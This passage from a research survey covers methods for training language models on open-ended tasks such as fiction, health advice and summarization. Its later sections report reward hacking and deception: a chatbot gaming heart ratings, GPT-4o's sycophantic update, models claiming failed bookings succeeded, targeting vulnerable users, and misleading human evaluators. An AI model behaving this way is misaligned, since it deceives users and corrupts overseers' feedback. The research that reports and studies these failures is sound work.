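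¼ × ⅔ + ¼ × ⅓ + ½ × 1 = 0.75

Equal weights would give 0.67. The extra weight makes the policy learn faster from the new criterion, while the older criteria help it retain what it learned earlier. The method takes a lot of computation because eight stories form 28 pairs, and judging each pair on 13 criteria requires 364 comparisons per prompt.

Every comparison has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always one half. The policy can't raise this average by making all its stories more flattering to the judge, as it could with scores out of 10. But the reward also doesn't show whether the stories are improving, so the researchers needed outside judges to measure progress.

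The paper gives a mathematical argument for judging one criterion at a time. If a judge considers K equally important criteria together and gives one verdict, that verdict carries only about 1/K² as much information about each criterion as a separate comparison would, or about 1/169 for 13 criteria. This assumes that neither the combined comparison nor the separate ones are one-sided.

### Did the model recognize its better stories?

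An experiment before training measured the generation-verification gap in fiction. A model wrote N stories for each prompt and chose the one that won the most comparisons against the others. GPT-5.2, used as the measure of true quality, rated the chosen stories above single, unselected ones more than half the time, even with N = 2. The advantage grew with N and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one.

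The experiment shows that Qwen's preferences agree with GPT-5.2's more often than chance. This is direct evidence that a model can usefully choose among its own stories, which *LitBench* could not provide because its judges read other writers' work. But the two models could share a preference for stories that readers find dull.

The paper also extends the earlier two-story formula to stories whose quality varies by degree. The gap is then the average difference in quality between two responses times the judge's skill above chance, with that skill counting more when the difference is large. For a small training step, the expected improvement is proportional to this gap. With several criteria, it is proportional to the weighted average of their gaps, so a criterion that favours worse stories reduces the total gain.

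### What RcRL achieved

Three professional annotators compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. The win rate did not depend significantly on whether the trained model's story was longer or shorter. These human preferences are stronger evidence than automatic judges' scores, but the trained model was compared only with the same model before training.

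The researchers also removed parts of the method. The table shows win rates against the base model on two writing benchmarks, with GPT-5.2 as the judge:

| Training method | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria at once, absolute scores | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Criteria added gradually, absolute scores | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| All criteria at once, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | 68.2% |
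| Criteria added gradually, pairwise comparisons (RcRL) | 73.9% | 69.3% |

Most of the gain came from comparing stories in pairs. Gradually adding the criteria brought another 4.3 points on one benchmark and 1.1 on the other, a modest effect given the theoretical factor of 169. Removing the special weight for the newest criterion also made little difference, with win rates of 72.1% and 66.1%.

Changing the order of the criteria had mixed results. Three random orders scored between 73.9% and 81.0% on FictionBench, at least as well as the designed order. But on Creative Writing v3 they scored 51.4%, 62.1% and 72.1%, so one barely beat the base model. Other judges also rated RcRL less favorably than GPT-5.2 did. Claude 4.5 Opus picked RcRL's stories over the base model's 59.2% of the time, but when it graded each story alone, it gave RcRL's a slightly lower average score, 40.0 against 40.8.

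Gradual training preserved more variety in word choice. At the end of training, the RcRL model had 93% of its original entropy, compared with 73% for a model trained on a fixed rubric with absolute scores. However, a model with high entropy can still reuse the same plots. The RcRL model also repeated phrases less often than the base model, while the fixed-rubric model repeated them more often and sometimes inserted stray symbols into its stories. The RcRL model kept improving past 1,000 steps, whereas the fixed-rubric model levelled off within a few hundred.

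The researchers chose the 100-step interval after training models on one criterion each, such as plot coherence or character development. Over 200 steps, the models kept improving on their own criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked near step 100 and then declined. Each criterion was a useful guide to quality at first but became a worse one with further training. Adding a new criterion near step 100 changes what the model is trained to improve before quality falls much.

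### The same method on health questions

On HealthBench, the researchers used 13 general criteria, including factual accuracy, safety and completeness, and added one every 50 steps. The table shows the improvement over Qwen3-4B on the full benchmark and on a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had confirmed:

| Training method | Full benchmark | Confirmed subset |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | +8.3% | +7.5% |
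| Separate rubric for each question | +13.5% | +10.5% |
| Criteria added gradually, absolute scores | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| RcRL | +14.6% | +25.4% |

Here the gradual schedule accounted for most of the gain, and pairwise comparison added little. The paper explains that a judge can check a criterion such as "lists the side effects" by reading a single response, but "has a clear plot" is harder to judge without a comparison.

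These results complicate Gunjal and colleagues' finding that general criteria do poorly. Their general list was simpler, and they applied every criterion from the start. The RcRL list also had an advantage on HealthBench because it was partly derived from that benchmark's rubrics, so the policy was trained on a summary of what the test rewards.

### How much of this was self-improvement?

The paper describes RcRL as working without new data, human annotations or stronger teacher models. This is true of the individual training rewards, which all came from the frozen starting model. But people wrote the 13 criteria for fiction, and the health criteria drew on physicians' work. Outside evaluations also informed the choice to switch criteria every 100 steps, since the reward can't show when overall quality peaks.

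It is unclear how much the human criteria contributed. A language model could probably have written most of them, such as natural dialogue or an effective ending. Gunjal and colleagues offer some support for this. Rubrics that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote without reference answers led to a HealthBench score of 31.9%, compared with 34.2% for rubrics by GPT-4o. However, the judge in that experiment was GPT-4o-mini. Neither study tests a model that both writes and applies its own criteria, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* leaves the automatic discovery of criteria to future work.

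The models were also small. In the Qwen family, the trained model's win rate against its starting version rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. A Llama model with only 3 billion parameters reached 76.4%, so size is not the only factor. The paper suggests that the method may work even better with frontier models. That is possible because larger models are better judges, but a leading model already writes coherent stories that follow the prompt, so it would have less to learn from the early criteria.

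### What a list of criteria leaves out

Huang and colleagues wrote a rubric for plain narrative that rewards simple language, restraint and a voice that feels genuine. They asked a model trained with it when it had felt most alive. The base model had replied that it had no such experiences, but the trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps and called its body "a symphony of ache". The rubric had no criterion for honesty, so it did not penalize the invented memory. The ornate phrase also shows that the judge did not reliably apply the criteria for simple language and restraint.

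One of RcRL's sample stories has similar problems. The first criterion was to follow the prompt, which specified an envoy whose cloak attracts curious looks, but the story never mentions a cloak. Another criterion penalizes moralizing endings, yet near the end the envoy announces that division "is not a failure. It is a choice." Pairwise comparison may help explain this, because if all eight stories end with a moral, the least preachy one still wins and training reinforces it.

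A list of criteria also can't easily capture how the parts of a story work together. Annotators preferred RcRL's stories overall 70.5% of the time, but no more than 66.5% of the time on any of the six qualities they rated. Small advantages on several qualities may have added up, which a weighted sum of scores can represent. The annotators may instead have responded to something that wasn't on the list, which a weighted sum would miss.

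The criteria favour a particular kind of fiction, with a clear chain of cause and effect, believable motives, meaningful stakes and a satisfying ending. A fable or an absurdist story can break several of these rules on purpose and be better for it. Adding criteria for every exception would make the list longer without specifying which ones suit a given story, and readers with different tastes would still want different lists.

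Advice raises a similar difficulty because its quality depends largely on what it leaves out. Most of the 13 health criteria reward a response for including details such as side effects, alternative diagnoses or follow-up steps. A frightened patient with a harmless rash may need only two reassuring sentences, and a response that covers every item could make the fear worse.

The largest gap is in correctness. The criterion that specifies about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate contains the expert's answer, so a judge with little medical knowledge can apply it. The general health criterion requires only that the medical information be correct. To apply it, a small model has to rely on what it has already learned, including the misconceptions that led to the mistake.

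## Can an open-ended task be turned into one with a checkable outcome?

Most open-ended tasks have no correct answer to write into a rubric, but a developer can sometimes change the task so that it has one. Suppose a program deletes a paragraph from one of five copies of a report, and a model summarizes each copy. No program can determine which summary is best, but this one can check a guess about which summary came from the damaged copy, because it recorded which copy it changed.

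### An answer by construction

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, call this approach reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards (RLSVR). It has four steps:

1. The training program draws a hidden fact z at random, such as which copy to damage, and records it.
2. The policy does the original task under conditions that depend on z.
3. A model tries to work out z from the finished work.
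4. The program compares the guess with its record and computes the rewards by a fixed rule.

The idea comes from self-supervised learning, in which the labels come from the data itself. For example, a developer can hide a word in a sentence and train a model to predict it, using the original word as the label. The model learns a great deal about language this way, which helps with other tasks. RLSVR applies this idea to rewards. It requires that the quality of the finished work affect how easily a model can guess z.

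### SpyRL

Wang and colleagues built one such system, SpyRL, based on the party game *Who Is the Spy?*. In each round, most players are civilians and receive the full task. One player, the spy, receives a version with a stretch of text missing. If the task is the story about the bear and the seal, the spy's copy might only say that a bear goes somewhere and returns home. Every player writes a story, then reads all the stories and votes for the one the spy seems to have written.

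A vote for the spy earns a reward of 1, and any other vote earns 0. The spy also earns 1 for voting for itself, because the system treats writing and voting as separate skills.

The writing reward depends on the votes that each story attracts. Let m_u be the number of votes for the spy, m_j the number for civilian j, m̄_c the average number per civilian, and n_c the number of civilians. The rewards are

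spy: r_u = −β(m_u − m̄_c)

civilian j: r_j = (β/n_c)(m_u − m̄_c) − λ(m_j − m̄_c)

The coefficient β sets the stakes between the spy and the civilians, who share equally whatever the spy loses. The coefficient λ sets the penalty for a civilian who looks more suspicious than the others. Take a game with four players and both coefficients at 1, in which the spy gets three votes and one civilian gets one. The average per civilian is 1/3, so the spy loses 2.67 and each civilian's share is 0.89:

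| Player | Votes | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spy | 3 | −(3 − 0.33) | −2.67 |
| Civilian A | 0 | 0.89 + 0.33 | 1.22 |
| Civilian B | 0 | 0.89 + 0.33 | 1.22 |
| Civilian C | 1 | 0.89 − 0.67 | 0.22 |

The rewards add up to zero. SpyRL then subtracts a running average for each role, because spies usually lose for reasons unrelated to their writing. If spies have averaged −2 and civilians 0.67, civilian C ends up with −0.44, and training makes that story less likely. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics, average accuracy on seven reasoning benchmarks rose from 41.4% to 50.4% with this correction but fell to 37.5% without it.

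SpyRL also trains the voters and writers in turns. It trains the voters until they name the spy about 90% of the time, then trains the writers until the voters are wrong 40% of the time or abstain in half the cases, and then repeats the cycle. Taking turns raised the model's accuracy on one set of mathematics problems from 68.2% to 79.5%, while training both at once lowered it to 53.1%, because the voters are poor early in training and their votes give the writers misleading feedback.

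### Who preferred the results

Wang and colleagues trained separate models to summarize government reports and to write stories. The table shows how often judges preferred each model's text after training to its text before training. The summarization figures are averages over five benchmarks.

| Task | Judge | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | GPT-4o | 73.9% | 75.4% |
| Summarization | Gemini-3.5-Flash | 79.8% | 76.1% |
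| Stories (WritingPrompts) | GPT-4o | 81.3% | 76.5% |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | Gemini-3.5-Flash | 81.8% | 77.8% |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | PhD students | 80.0% | – |

The summaries also shared more wording with reference summaries. On government reports, the smaller model's ROUGE-L score, which measures this overlap, rose from 30.2 to 36.7. In two earlier self-play methods, R-Zero and Absolute Zero, one part of the system sets problems for another to solve. These methods did little to improve the smaller model's stories, which had win rates of 48.8% and 54.0% on WritingPrompts.

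The students' verdicts are the best evidence here that the stories improved. Ten students ranked anonymous stories for 400 prompts, half from WritingPrompts and half from a second benchmark. On the second benchmark, they preferred the trained model's stories 85.0% of the time. Only one student judged each prompt, so the results don't show how much readers disagreed. When GPT-4o picked SpyRL's story, the students agreed 91% of the time, but they preferred SpyRL in about 78% of all comparisons, so agreement would have been high even if GPT-4o had chosen at random.

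Training with the game worked about as well as training with an expensive judge. Wang and colleagues trained two other models with rubrics, one graded by Qwen3.5-27B and one by GPT-4o. On WritingPrompts, SpyRL's stories beat the Qwen-graded model's 59.3% of the time and the GPT-4o-graded model's 48.9% of the time. Grading cost about $200 with Qwen and $900 with GPT-4o, while SpyRL needed no outside grader. GPT-4o apparently also judged this comparison, which may have favoured the model trained on its grades.

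It is less clear that the hidden spy caused the improvement in the stories. In mathematics, the full game raised accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 71.6% for a version in which every player saw the same text. Wang and colleagues don't report this comparison for writing, so some of the improvement there may have come from several copies of a model criticizing one another's stories.

### Do suspicious stories tend to be worse?

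The approach depends on lower-quality texts drawing more suspicion. To test this, Wang and colleagues ran 100 games with story prompts and 100 with government reports. GPT-4o ranked the five texts in each game from best to worst. In both tasks, texts that attracted more votes had worse average ranks.

This is weaker support than it seems, because the averages include the spy. A player with missing information will often write a worse text and attract more votes, which would produce the correlation even if the votes were unrelated to how well the civilians wrote. A better test would leave out the spy and check whether the civilians who drew suspicion wrote worse than the others. It is also unclear how much the spy in the writing game knew, because the paper describes the spy as losing 20% of the prompt, but its published instructions to players state that the spy saw no prompt at all. A spy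 with no prompt would often write about the wrong subject, and voters could catch it without judging quality.

### An exact answer to a different question

The program can verify who the spy was, but not whether a story is good. Suppose one civilian writes that the bear walked to the beach, met a seal, became its friend and walked home. The story is dull, but it includes every detail of the prompt, so a careful voter won't suspect it. Another civilian tells the story from the seal's point of view, with the bear as a distant shape on the sand. Readers might love it, but one voter thinks the writer hadn't seen the whole prompt. In the example above, the dull story would earn 1.22 and the better one 0.22.

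Under the reward equations, civilians' rewards differ only if some of them receive votes, and every vote for a civilian is a mistake. If all four players correctly name the spy, each civilian gets 1.33, regardless of how good their story is. The votes that the program can confirm as correct therefore don't help it choose between two fully informed stories. That choice depends entirely on wrong votes, for which the voters earn nothing. The paper's pseudocode describes the writers' rewards as "non-verifiable".

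Wrong votes can still be informative if voters tend to suspect the weaker civilians. SpyRL encourages this by telling voters to look for shallow, generic or badly constructed stories as well as those that don't fit the prompt. A dull story might then attract votes, but those votes would be the model's own opinions about quality, guided by a list of faults that people wrote and subject to the biases of any model that judges its own work. Training the voters may not preserve this standard, because the program picks the spy at random and the spy's identity therefore contains no information about readers' taste. If voters learn that dull but accurate stories usually come from civilians, they get more reward by ignoring dullness.

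Wang and colleagues argue that a constructed task doesn't have to measure quality exactly if it exercises many of the same abilities as the real one. They base this on self-supervised learning, where a model learns grammar, facts and style by filling in hidden words, even though nobody needs the words filled in. Their results suggest that the overlap in abilities varies. GPT-4o preferred stories from a model trained on the summarization game to the untrained model's 59.1% of the time, but preferred those from a model trained on the mathematics game only 40.9% of the time.

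The defence explains how SpyRL can improve writing, and the students' preferences suggest that it did. But the comparison with hidden words is limited, because developers usually train a model further after it has learned to fill gaps, which can correct habits that were useful only for that exercise. In SpyRL, the stories are the product, so readers would see the effects of any habit of playing safe to avoid suspicion.

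### Turning preferences into multiple-choice questions

A developer who already has data on people's preferences can construct a question more simply. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, started with about 20,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They showed the policy both responses in random order and had it reason about which was better before answering A or B. The reward was 1 if its choice matched the recorded preference and 0 otherwise.

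The policy practises judging in this exercise, although the goal is better writing. On its own, the exercise also made the model's responses much shorter. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a small amount of ordinary training with a reward model R, so that the full objective was

average reward on the multiple-choice questions + 0.1 · average of R(y|x)

The second average covers only a few prompts, 5% of one of their other datasets. The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1:

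| Training | Creative Writing v3 | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 32.7 |
| DPO on the preference pairs | 58.3 | 33.8 |
| Reward model alone | 69.5 | 37.5 |
| Multiple choice and some reward-model training | 75.7 | 40.8 |

DPO training on preference pairs from the same source produced little gain, so the pairs alone can't explain the improvement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working out why one response is better teaches the model something that imitating the better response doesn't. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* similarly found that practice at verification improved generation.

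The averages warrant some caution because nearly half of the 3.3-point lead over the reward model came from a single benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where a language model does the judging. Also, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had no special training in reasoning, averaged only 0.5 points higher with the method than with the reward model alone.

This method needs more outside information than SpyRL, namely a large set of preferences and a trained reward model. The program can check exactly whether the policy chose the response marked as preferred. But if two readers disagree about a poem, the "correct" answer is the opinion of whichever reader supplied the label.

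### Making a reference answer more likely

Sometimes a developer has a good reference answer but no program that can compare it with the policy's response. For example, two correct proofs of the same theorem may share hardly a sentence. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes JEPO, a method that avoids this comparison. The policy writes its reasoning, and JEPO then calculates how likely the policy would be to continue with the reference answer. Reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely earns a higher reward.

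Ideally, training would raise the total probability of the reference over all possible lines of reasoning. That is hard to optimize from samples, so JEPO raises a lower bound on its logarithm instead:

log π(a*|x) = log E[π(a*|x,c)] ≥ E[log π(a*|x,c)]

Here E is the average over lines of reasoning that the policy might write. Suppose it writes one of two, each half the time, and the reference has a probability of 50% after the first and 2% after the second. The true probability is the average, 26%, but the lower bound corresponds to only 10%. JEPO can narrow this gap by averaging the probabilities of several samples before taking the logarithm.

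Each update uses reinforcement learning to make the first line of reasoning more common, because its reward (log 0.5 = −0.69) is higher than the other's (log 0.02 = −3.91). The same update also uses supervised training to teach the policy to write the reference answer after the reasoning it has produced.

Tang and colleagues tested JEPO on three sets of math problems, using Llama 3.1 models. On problems with short answers, it did about as well as RLVR. On a second set, where software couldn't check at least 40% of the answers, JEPO learned from all of the problems and did slightly better than RLVR when a language model helped with the grading. On the third set, which consisted of proofs, the model assigned higher probability to unseen reference proofs after JEPO than after supervised training. But nobody graded the proofs that the model wrote, so this result doesn't show that it became better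 at proving theorems.

On the second set, RLVR made the policy's answers more accurate without making the reference answers more likely. The policy's answers were often correct but in a different form from the reference answers. A reward based on the likelihood of the reference answers would have increased little despite this improvement.

The same problem is much greater in fiction. If the reference is one author's story about the bear and the seal, an equally good story with a different plot does not make that author's sentences more likely. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) nevertheless uses the probability of reference text as a reward, with a method that resembles the reinforcement-learning half of JEPO. A story in progress constrains what can come next, so a published continuation may be a more useful reference for it than a published story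 would be for a one-sentence prompt.

*Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (2025) introduced VeriFree, a method that also replaces the verifier with the policy's own probability of the reference answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that such methods don't suit creative writing because they assume a unique correct answer. JEPO and VeriFree don't need a verifier, but someone has to write or find a reference answer for every training prompt.

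### Judging against a reference

A judge can use a reference more flexibly. It decides whether the policy's response agrees with the reference, so a correct answer in different words can still get credit. Tang and colleagues did this when they evaluated the second set of problems. If the software rejected an answer, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model compared it with the reference five times, and they used the majority verdict. Measured accuracy rose by about 25%, in part because the judge accepted correct answers that the software had rejected.

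They didn't use these verdicts in training because a policy can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues did train with a judge despite that risk, and their policy did better on HealthBench when they gave the judge a reference answer.

A reference helps most when a response has to agree with it, as when a medical explanation must give the same dose. Two stories can both be good without agreeing on anything. A judge can use a published story as an example of the expected standard, but it must still decide whether a different story is equally good.

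### A critic whose objections someone checks

In many tasks, a program can check individual claims even though it can't judge the whole response. A biography may contain 30 facts, and checking them all takes a lot of work. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a second model, the critic, to pick the fact most likely to be wrong. An outside validator then checks that fact against Wikipedia. If the fact is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the model that wrote the biography gets 0. The rewards are swapped if the fact is right.

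The writer π therefore trains against the most damaging objection that the critic π_c can find:

maximize over π, minimize over π_c: average of R(s,a,c)

Here s is the prompt, a is the response, c is the critic's objection, and R is 1 if the response passes the check and 0 if it fails. A biography with 29 correct facts and one error would score 97% if the validator checked every fact and averaged the results, but it scores 0 with a perfect critic, because the critic would object to the one error.

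Training with the critic raised the share of correct facts in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. RLAC also worked for code. A typical coding problem has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the critic proposes a test that the program might fail. With 2,000 training problems, RLAC raised one model's average score on code benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2. A method that used about 22,000 problems and a fixed set of tests reached 52.3.

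Wu and colleagues also varied the critic and the validator, using the smaller Qwen3-4B:

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Learning critic, random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Fixed critic, real verdicts | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Learning critic, real verdicts | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

When the validator's verdicts were random, the model ended up slightly worse than before training, so a clever critic can't make up for an unreliable validator. Training with the fixed critic produced the highest share of correct facts, but partly because the model wrote fewer facts. Even a correct check can reward a model for leaving facts out, since a biography that gives only a person's name and date of birth would pass any critic.

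Wu and colleagues expect their approach to extend to stories, but they haven't tested this. It could catch some faults. When a model trained with RcRL left out the cloak that its prompt required, a critic could have pointed to the omission and a text search could have confirmed it. But if the critic objects that the friendship between the bear and the seal develops too quickly, a text search can't confirm that, so the validator would have to be a reader or a model standing in for one.

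## Can users and real-world results supply the missing signal?

Once a company releases a model, people rate its stories, edit them, ask for sequels or close the window. Its advice also has consequences, such as lower blood pressure or a failed business. These reactions and results come from outside the model, so the data processing inequality no longer limits it to the information it started with. But a reaction can depend on many things besides quality.

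### Judging a cake before anyone eats it

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the general case for learning from consequences. It argues against rewards based on "human prejudgement", such as an expert's verdict on a cake recipe after only reading it. A grounded reward comes from the result, for example from someone who eats the cake and reports how it tastes. Other grounded signals include resting heart rate, exam results, sales, profit and likes.

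"Welcome to the Era of Experience" mainly argues that a model's discoveries are limited when people judge its actions before seeing the results. If an expert underrates an unusual treatment, a model trained on the expert's approval will learn to avoid it, however well it works. The paper cites AlphaZero as evidence of what experience can do, since it found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. But AlphaZero learned from games with a definite winner, so its success doesn't show whether likes or sales are reliable enough to learn from.

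The system also needs a way to choose which signals to use. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that selects and combines them to suit the user's goal. If the goal is to improve fitness, the network might use heart rate, sleep and steps. The user would report how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust the combination. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning from measurements. That feedback can correct a bad reward only if users notice the harm and object to it. Silver and Sutton concede that their approach doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

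### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) argues that AI companies are wasting their most valuable data. Patel, a podcaster, estimates that 30–50% of a company's computing power goes into serving users. These interactions reveal what people need and where the model goes wrong, but they do little to improve the model. Companies instead train on large numbers of artificial tasks with checkable results.

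A model can already use what it learns within one conversation, and a longer memory for text would extend this. But Patel argues that the lessons are lost unless training puts them into the model's parameters, a process researchers call continual learning. He leaves open whether enough training on checkable tasks would produce a model that can learn any new job within a session.

Researchers disagree about how hard continual learning is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is some evidence that it is easier than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted it would be solved satisfactorily in 2026. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that Sutton has cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

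### Hearts in a chatbot

Meta tried a simple form of learning from users with its chatbot, Meta AI. Users can add a heart to a message, and do so for about one in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week.

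The prediction worked well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with this reward alongside separate ones for helpfulness and safety, and varied the weight on hearts:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
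|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful, and at the highest weight it sometimes said goodbye on every turn. People often add a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye without first having a good conversation. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

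Hearts come from an unrepresentative set of users and conversations. They cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. In the training data, every message without a heart counts as a failure. Suppose 1,000 people read each of two stories. The first pleases 900, but only 1% of those react, which gives 9 hearts. The second pleases 300, and 5% of those react, which gives 15. Training would favour the second story, although three times as many people enjoyed the first.

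Each message also provides very little information. If users give one heart per thousand messages, a user's reaction carries at most 0.011 bits on average, while a reader's choice between two stories can carry a full bit, so it takes almost 90 messages to match one such comparison. The live test was noisy even though each version of the chatbot answered at least a million prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% gain runs from about 0.7% to 19%.

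### Elections, drug trials and online shops

Users can react to a response with a heart within seconds, but testing a new drug in patients takes much longer, however quickly a model designs it. Silver and Sutton suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI self-improvement.

Long tasks also make it hard to tell which actions caused the result, a difficulty known as credit assignment. Suppose a model gives a candidate 500 pieces of advice over a year and the candidate wins the election. If training rewards every piece equally, it reinforces the bad advice along with the good. To tell them apart, a developer would have to rerun the campaign many times with different advice.

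In programming, a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a piece of software and see which attempts to add a feature succeed. Patel calls tasks that can be repeated this way "grindable" and argues that this matters as much as being able to check the result. Buying something on Amazon is easy to check, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand bots practising the same purchase. He thinks this helps explain why models have learned to operate computers more slowly than to write code, though he also mentions a shortage of good visual training data. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly says that the environment must allow new attempts, allow many of them, and reward each one automatically.

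Developers can build copies of shops and email programs, and Patel expects better coding models to make this much easier, but they can't copy an electorate. It is also hard to repeat a test on the same reader, because someone who has read one version of the bear-and-seal story already knows the plot of the next. If eight different people read eight versions, their scores reflect differences in taste as well as differences between the stories. A simulated reader avoids both problems, but it is another language model acting as a judge, so it doesn't provide the new information that real readers would.

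Video recommendation avoids most of these difficulties because each choice is small, the reaction is quick and the next user provides another trial. In live tests in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), training on users' actual behaviour raised watch time by 0.61%, while training on a reward model raised it by 0.54%. The report says real feedback reduces the risk of reward hacking. Without a reward model, the system can't exploit that model's errors, but it can still increase watch time by recommending videos that people later regret watching.

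### Learning from citations

Training on past results can avoid both the delay and the lack of repeat attempts. A paper from 2015 has already accumulated citations, so a model can practise predicting them as often as the developer likes. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. A judge model read the titles and abstracts, reasoned in writing and earned a reward if it picked the paper with more citations.

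The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B. A choice counted as correct only if the judge made it in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

On the first test, the much newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6%. A judge trained only on computer science papers also improved in mathematics and physics. Gains of 8 to 12 points remained when both papers in a pair were by the same academic or covered similar topics, so the judge had learned more than which authors and subjects are popular. But pairs with a clear difference in citations are easier to judge than the close decisions researchers often face.

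Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge, trained in the same way, to reward a model for proposing research. The model read a highly cited paper and wrote several follow-up ideas, which the judge compared in pairs, as in RcRL. Three leading language models, voting by majority, preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter model's ideas to the untrained model's 81.5% of the time. The figure was 73.0% when the reward came from a judge with no training on citations, so most of the gain didn't require that training.

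Nobody carried out the ideas, so it is unknown whether they would work. The judge also learned from abstracts of finished papers, which report what the researchers found, but it scores the policy's abstracts, which describe work that nobody has done. The policy could therefore raise its reward by writing abstracts that promise bigger results. Citations are also an imperfect guide to importance, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, because some influential papers attract few at first.

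### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model handled memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable responses. This was an early assessment, and because several things changed at once, it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

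Before the release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and in a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. These trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If ratings favour agreeable answers in training, they will also favour them in the trial, so the trial was a poor way to detect sycophancy.

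OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Its first public explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. According to *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

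### What users can't see

Users can see flattery, but they may lack the facts to notice a lie. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied such cases by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users asked the model to book travel, but the booking tool failed. They saw only the model's reply and tended to rate it badly if it mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. A real traveller would eventually discover the lie, but by then the good rating would already be in the training data.

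In another setting, simulated users asked for support with problems such as drug use. Even when only 2% of them rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behavior, it learned to recognize those users from their background and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. An average over all users would barely reveal this. The researchers wrote these vulnerable users to be gullible or dependent on the chatbot, so the experiment shows that such targeting can emerge, but not how often it would in practice.

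*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with real people. It used two tasks with known answers to compare people's approval with correctness. In the first, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and experienced student programmers had ten minutes to test it. The model received a reward of 1 if its program passed two very simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

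| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Approval can rise anyway because people also approve of mistakes. If a share p of outputs is correct, and people accept a share t of the correct ones and f of the wrong ones, then

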